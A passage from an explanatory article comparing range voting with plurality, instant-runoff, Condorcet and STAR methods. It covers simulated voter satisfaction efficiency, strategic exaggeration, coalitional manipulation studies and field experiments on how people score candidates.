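| Condorcet method | 85.2% | 42.6% | 85.4% | 41.3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 78.5% | 39.1% | 76.3% | 39.2% |
| Plurality voting | 67.6% | 39.1% | 62.3% | 39.2% |
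| Random majority | 39.1% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Random favourite | 22.2% | 22.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Range voting performs considerably worse when every voter is strategic, but it still does about as well as instant-runoff voting with honest voters and far better than the two truthful rules at the bottom of the table.

When utilities are independent, random favourite does poorly because only the drawn voter is better off, on average, than with a random candidate. With five candidates, that voter's average utility rises from 1/2 to 5/6, so the total gain is only 1/3, however many voters there are. The best candidate's advantage over a random one grows with the square root of the number of voters, from about 1.5 with 20 voters to about 15 with 2,000. Random favourite's VSE is therefore only about 2% with 2,000 voters. No other rule that uses a single ballot, including the quadratic lottery,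 can do better in this model.

Smith also simulated badly informed voters. In one version, each voter's estimate of each utility contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.99, although the true utilities lie between 0 and 1. With 200 voters and five candidates, the VSE of honest range voting falls to 26%, and that of honest plurality voting to 19%. Range voting still comes first, but when voters are this badly informed, informing them better would help far more than changing the voting rule.

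### Why honest range voting comes first

The result for honest voters nearly follows from the definitions. If voters' scores were equal to their utilities, range voting would have zero regret, which Smith uses as the baseline. Honest range voters in the simulation rescale their utilities to fill the scale, and all of honest range voting's regret comes from that rescaling.

The loss from rescaling is largest with two candidates, where range voting becomes a majority vote. With 20 voters and random utilities, its VSE is then about 81%, compared with 97% for five candidates. When there are two random candidates, the gap between a voter's utilities for them can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1, so rescaling greatly distorts the voters' stakes. With five candidates, the gaps between best and worst are more alike, and their standard deviation falls from 71% of the average gap to 27%.

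Merrill instead normalised the utilities before adding them up, so a majority vote between two candidates scored 100%. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen define welfare the same way. Under this definition, honest range voting has zero regret, so no simulation is needed.

Honest range voting is not the best method under every model of utility. Smith (2009), in *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*, describes a model in which voters' opinions follow a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution and a candidate's utility falls with their straight-line distance from the voter. In a very large electorate, this model makes Condorcet methods optimal, but not range voting. Small departures from perfect symmetry can make range voting better than Condorcet methods.

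A large study from 2025 had similar results. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters, using nearly a million hours of processor time. Condorcet methods and the Borda count gave the highest expected utility, and instant-runoff and plurality voting did much worse. Holliday and Pacuit calculated a percentage for each election and then took the mean, while VSE is calculated from the average regrets across all elections. VSE therefore gives more weight to elections in which a random candidate has a higher regret. If a rule has a regret of 1 in each of two elections, and a random candidate has a regret of 10 in the first and 1 in the second, VSE is 1 − 2/11, or 82%, but the mean of the two percentages, 90% and 0%, is 45%.

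### Where the polls come from

The result for strategic voters is more informative, but it depends heavily on the simulated polls. Smith makes candidates 1 and 2 the front-runners in every election, whatever the voters think of them. The justification is that all the candidates are alike before the utilities are drawn, so a poll could have put them in any order. But the polls therefore contain no information about which candidates are good.

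This badly hurts plurality voting. Every strategic voter chooses between the two front-runners, so the winner is whichever of two effectively random candidates the majority prefers. That is why strategic plurality and random majority have the same VSE in the table. Smith proves that in a large electorate of strategic voters, instant-runoff voting and several Condorcet methods also elect the preferred front-runner. But under range voting, voters can give the maximum score to a front-runner and to everyone they like better, so a popular third candidate can still win.

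Real front-runners usually have a lot of support. In Smith's simulation with 20 voters, five candidates and random utilities, strategic plurality has a regret of 0.915. If the polls instead identified the two candidates with the highest welfare, tossing a coin between them would give a regret of about 0.43, and a majority vote would give less. Plurality would then have a lower regret with strategic voters than with honest ones (0.486). If strategic range voting stayed at 0.316, plurality's regret would be at most 1.4 times as high, instead of 2.9 times. Range voting's advantage with strategic voters is therefore largest when the polls mislead them.

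*Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn, 2017) describes simulations with six candidates in which the two front-runners are usually the right ones. The discussion also shows that a crude strategy can easily distort the results. The strategy for instant-runoff voting assumed that nobody else was voting strategically. If several candidates could beat the honest winner, it would elect the least popular of them. Depending on the scenario, the best rules in these simulations were ranked pairs (a Condorcet method), STAR voting and range voting.

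In STAR voting, voters score the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. Each ballot then counts as one vote for whichever finalist the voter scored higher. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, compared STAR with other rules in 10,000 simulated electorates, each with 5,001 voters and six candidates. The voters and candidates formed clusters of opinion, and the voters learned who was likely to win from an approval poll with some random error.

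STAR voting and a Condorcet method called Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE. Taking account of the polls raised VSE under every rule that gave voters an incentive to do it. Smith, by contrast, found that strategic voting made every ordinary rule worse when there were more than two candidates.

Wolk and colleagues also estimated how much voters gain from various strategies. They changed a group's ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. They recorded the last voter's gain as a share of the difference between that voter's favourite and an average candidate, then averaged this over all the elections, including those in which the winner never changed. The most rewarding strategy gained 14% under plurality, 10% under approval voting, 3% under instant-runoff voting and 2% under STAR voting. They did not test strategies for range voting without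 a runoff. The incentive to vote strategically may be even larger there than under approval voting, because a sincere range ballot can contain middle scores that are worth exaggerating.

Many of these researchers campaign for a voting method. Smith co-founded the Center for Range Voting in 2005, five years after the first simulation, and Shentrup's figures are on its website. Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting. According to the coalition's *Election Accuracy*, Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science in 2017 and joined the coalition's board in 2020. Wolk and colleagues disclose Wolk's position and explain that Quinn had expected the early simulations to favour a different family of rules. Both they and Smith published their code.

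The simulations are easier to check than the claims that some campaigners base on them. In a 2009 lecture, Smith estimated that each day's delay in adopting range voting causes about 5,500 deaths. No simulation of voting rules can support the assumption behind one calculation of this figure, which is that range voting in the United States would reduce by 5% the risk of a disaster that kills two billion people within 50 years.

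### When only one side exaggerates

Most of these simulations treat voters as all honest or all strategic. A mixture of the two can be worse than either. Suppose 60 voters score A at 1 and B at 0.4, another 40 score B at 1 and A at 0.6, and everyone scores C at 0. Strategic voters exaggerate by lowering their second choice's score to 0.

| Who exaggerates | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 84 | 64 | A |
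| Only the 60 | 84 | 40 | A |
| Only the 40 | 60 | 64 | B |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | A |

A is the best candidate and the majority's favourite, but loses if only the minority exaggerates, because the majority's honest scores give B 24 points. The 40 minority voters then gain 0.4 each, and the 60 majority voters lose 0.6 each.

Critics of range voting consider this its main fault. The strategic ballot is so obvious that some people will use it, while others will score honestly because they take the instructions literally or think honesty is right. Critics make an exception for groups whose members all want what is best for the group, as a panel awarding research grants might.

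Smith reports almost the opposite complaint from Terrill Bouricius, who supports instant-runoff voting, that voters cannot tell which ballot is better without knowing the totals. Suppose two voters who love Z and hate X have yet to vote in an approval election. If the totals so far are 61 for X, 60 for Y and 55 for Z, they should approve both Y and Z to stop X. But if the totals are 61 for Y, 60 for Z and 55 for X, they should approve only Z. The two complaints are compatible because voters can easily see that they should exaggerate, but it is harder to know whether to raise or lower a middle score.

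Supporters reply that an obvious strategy is available to everyone, while a subtle one favours experts. This is a good argument if the two sides are about equally sophisticated. Let s be the share of the 40 who exaggerate and t the share of the 60 who do. A's lead is then

20 − 24s + 24t

If s and t are equal, A wins by 20 points. B wins only if s exceeds t by more than 5/6. Even if all 40 of B's supporters exaggerate, A wins as long as at least 11 of A's 60 supporters do too. Supporters of range voting also expect each side to retaliate if it sees the other organising, so one-sided exaggeration would not last. Retaliation is less certain when a party privately advises its supporters just before a secret ballot. In a closer race, a much smaller difference between s and t would be enough to change the winner.

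Another reply is that range voting may be better even for the voters whom others exploit. If a pump gives two neighbours two litres of water each but lets one cheat the other out of half a litre, the cheated neighbour still gets 1.5 litres, more than the one litre each would get from a cheat-proof pump. Smith's averages make this plausible for elections in general, since range voting with only strategic voters has less regret than plurality with only honest ones. But the analogy fails in the 60–40 election, where plurality would elect A and give each of the 60 a utility of 1, while range voting with one-sided exaggeration gives them only 0.4.

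Other rules can also penalise naive voters. Under plurality, someone who votes for a hopeless favourite has no influence on the choice between the front-runners, whereas under range voting each of the honest 60 has 60% of the influence of a voter who exaggerates. STAR voting protects the 60 completely, because A and B go to the runoff and A wins it by 60 to 40. The drawback is that the runoff ignores how much the scores differ. In the three-voter example, A and B would be the finalists even if everyone were honest, and B would win by two votes to one.

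Some exaggeration may do no harm. Smith describes a 2006 study of 623,700 elections, each with 23 voters and a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate. Half-honest, half-strategic range voting had an average regret of 1.94, slightly below the 2.03 of fully honest range voting. This is possible because rescaled honest scores are not the true utilities, so some distortions can cancel out. The result is reassuring about exaggeration spread across the electorate, but it provides little evidence about cases where all the exaggeration comes from one side.

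### How often a coalition could change the winner

Another group of studies counts the elections in which one-sided strategy could succeed. An election is open to coalitional manipulation if the voters who prefer some candidate x to the honest winner w could elect x by changing their ballots together while everyone else votes honestly. Under range voting, the coalition gives x the maximum score and every other candidate the minimum. To overtake w, it needs more members than the total number of points by which the other voters score w above x. In the 60–40 election, the 60 honest voters each score w 0.6 above x, for a total of 36, so a coalition of 40 is large enough.

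Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 voting rules on three-candidate elections from six sources. The largest source was a long-running German survey in which people rate politicians, usually with about 1,000 respondents at a time. They treated the ratings as utilities and formed 126,637 elections from every set of three politicians in each survey.

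| Rule | Honest ballots elect the best candidate | No coalition can change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, original ratings | 100% | 18% |
| Range voting, rescaled ratings | 95.5% | 70% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 72% |
| Condorcet–Hare | 95.2% | 98% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5% | 98% |
| Plurality voting | 90.3% | 77% |
| Random favourite | 52% | 100% |

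Range voting again gets a perfect score by definition, since the ratings are both the ballots and the utilities. Once voters rescale their ratings, range voting is hardly better at finding the best candidate than the other serious rules. Pivato's statistical argument about large electorates helps explain this small difference, because it also applies to rules such as Borda and approval voting.

Rescaling also makes range voting much harder to manipulate. Without it, people who rate two politicians 6 and 5 out of 10 leave a small gap, which a coalition using the whole scale can easily overcome. But even with rescaling, range voting is much more vulnerable than instant-runoff voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues prefer Condorcet–Hare, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. The earlier *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013)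 likewise found that Borda, Coombs (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places), approval and range voting were the most vulnerable of eight rules, and instant-runoff voting the least.

Results from real ballots are similar. In 41% of 162 American instant-runoff elections, one candidate was so strong that no coalition could have changed the result under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Such rules were therefore open to manipulation in at most 59% of these elections. Range voting was open to manipulation in more than 59%, and instant-runoff voting and its close relatives in only a few per cent. In 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, the limit for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner was 93%, and range voting again exceeded it. With 11 films, a coalition could on average have made almost any of them win.

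Both datasets have drawbacks for judging range voting. The American ballots were rankings, so the analysis used made-up scores based on each candidate's rank. The film ratings were genuine scores, and users had a reason to be honest because their ratings improved Netflix's recommendations. But the test used the 1 to 5 ratings without rescaling them, which makes manipulation easier, as it does in the German data.

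An example shows why range voting can be more vulnerable to strategic voting than plurality, even when honest scores are evenly spaced. Of 120 voters, 40 rank A first, B second and C third, and each of the other five rankings has 16 supporters. If everyone gives their first choice 1, their second 0.5 and their third 0, A wins with 72 points to B's 60 and C's 48. But if the 48 voters who prefer B to A give B 1 and the others 0, B beats A by 68 to 64. Under plurality, those 48 voters cannot make B win, because 56 voters rank A first. Electorates of this kind, with one ranking more common than the rest and the rest equally common, are quite good predictors of which ranking-based rules are most vulnerable on the American and Netflix data.

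These percentages measure the opportunity to manipulate elections, assuming that the coalition knows the other ballots, all its members cooperate and nobody on the other side responds. Green-Armytage and colleagues stress that it is much harder to determine how often people actually manipulate elections and how much this reduces welfare.

### How people score candidates

The best-known field experiments on range voting took place in France. During the first round of the 2012 presidential election, Antoinette Baujard and four colleagues invited people who had just voted to fill in unofficial ballots, and 2,340 took part. They found that the official two-round system favoured candidates who aroused strong feelings, while evaluative voting favoured those with broad support. This fits the theory, since a candidate who is many people's second choice gets no official votes from them but can get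 a good score. It does not prove that electing such candidates would have produced the highest welfare, because the voters' true utilities were unknown.

The experimenters also varied the scale, using scores of 0, 1 and 2 on some ballots, −1, 0 and 1 on others, and whole numbers from 0 to 20 on the rest. If voters only translated their utilities into scores, the scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 would be equivalent, since subtracting 1 from every score cannot change the winner. In practice, people used them differently. They treated negative scores as more than the lower part of the scale, and this affected some candidates more than others. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon returned to the problem in a 2021 paper, calling such scale effects "regrettable" in the title.

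Blank scores are one way the scale could change a result. Suppose a blank counts as 0. Of 100 voters, half give a controversial candidate the top score and half the bottom one. Ten give a little-known candidate the top score, and the other 90 leave that candidate blank. On the scale from 0 to 2, the controversial candidate wins by 100 to 20. On the scale from −1 to 1, the little-known candidate wins by 10 to 0. The equivalence theorem in *Preference intensity representation* does not predict such effects, because it assumes strategic voters who understand that only differences between scores matter. Real voters' scores also measure utility less reliably than those of honest voters in a simulation.

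The share of scores at the ends of the scale is an unreliable measure of strategic voting because it also depends on the number of levels. If honest utilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and voters rounded them to the nearest available score, half of all scores would be extreme with three levels, but only 5% with the 21 levels from 0 to 20. Honest voters who dislike many candidates in a crowded race may also give all of them 0. A better test would compare how the same people score the same candidates before and after a poll shows new front-runners. Strategic voters would move some of the candidates they moderately like from one end of the scale to the other.

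Evidence from the United States has a similar limitation. IVN's *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* describes a poll that included approval and score ballots, and reports that people supported their honest favourite under both. This suggests that voters did not abandon their favourites, but it does not rule out exaggeration, because a strategic range voter also gives their favourite the maximum score and exaggerates the scores of the candidates in between.

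Changing the ballot may also matter less in practice than in theory. In 2019, Andreas Darmann, Julia Grundner and Christian Klamler reported considerable agreement between evaluative voting and classical rules in survey data. If most rules would elect the same candidate, as they do in many of the simulated elections, then honest scoring or exaggeration will rarely change the result.

In the laboratory, experimenters can choose people's utilities by paying them according to who wins. Karine Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues did this in 2010 with candidates placed along a line. Participants earned more the closer the winner was to their assigned position. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual ballots very well under plurality and approval voting. People relied on simple rules of thumb under the two-round system and mostly voted sincerely under the single transferable vote,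 which works like instant-runoff voting when there is one winner. The experimenters concluded that people vote strategically as long as the calculations are not too demanding.

This supports the critics of range voting, since strategic ballots are as easy to work out in range voting as in approval voting. But approval voting has no middle scores, so the experiment does not show how many people would give up honest middle scores for a small expected gain. The participants also had only money at stake, and voted several times in small groups. In his lecture, Smith dismisses experiments with paid subjects as expensive and "not really real".

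Unofficial ballots have the opposite problem, because they involve real candidates but no stakes. Exaggerating cannot help anyone's candidate, so an honest ballot in a French experiment does not show that the voter would be honest in a binding election. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been unusually interested in politics or unusually willing to follow instructions. They had seen no polls conducted under range voting, and no party had advised its supporters on how to score. The two-round system had also influenced which candidates ran and which ones voters took seriously.

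Official elections would avoid most of these problems, but the closest recent examples use only two scores. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018, and St. Louis followed in 2020. Their ballots can show how many candidates voters support when the result counts, but not whether voters would use the middle scores on a longer scale.
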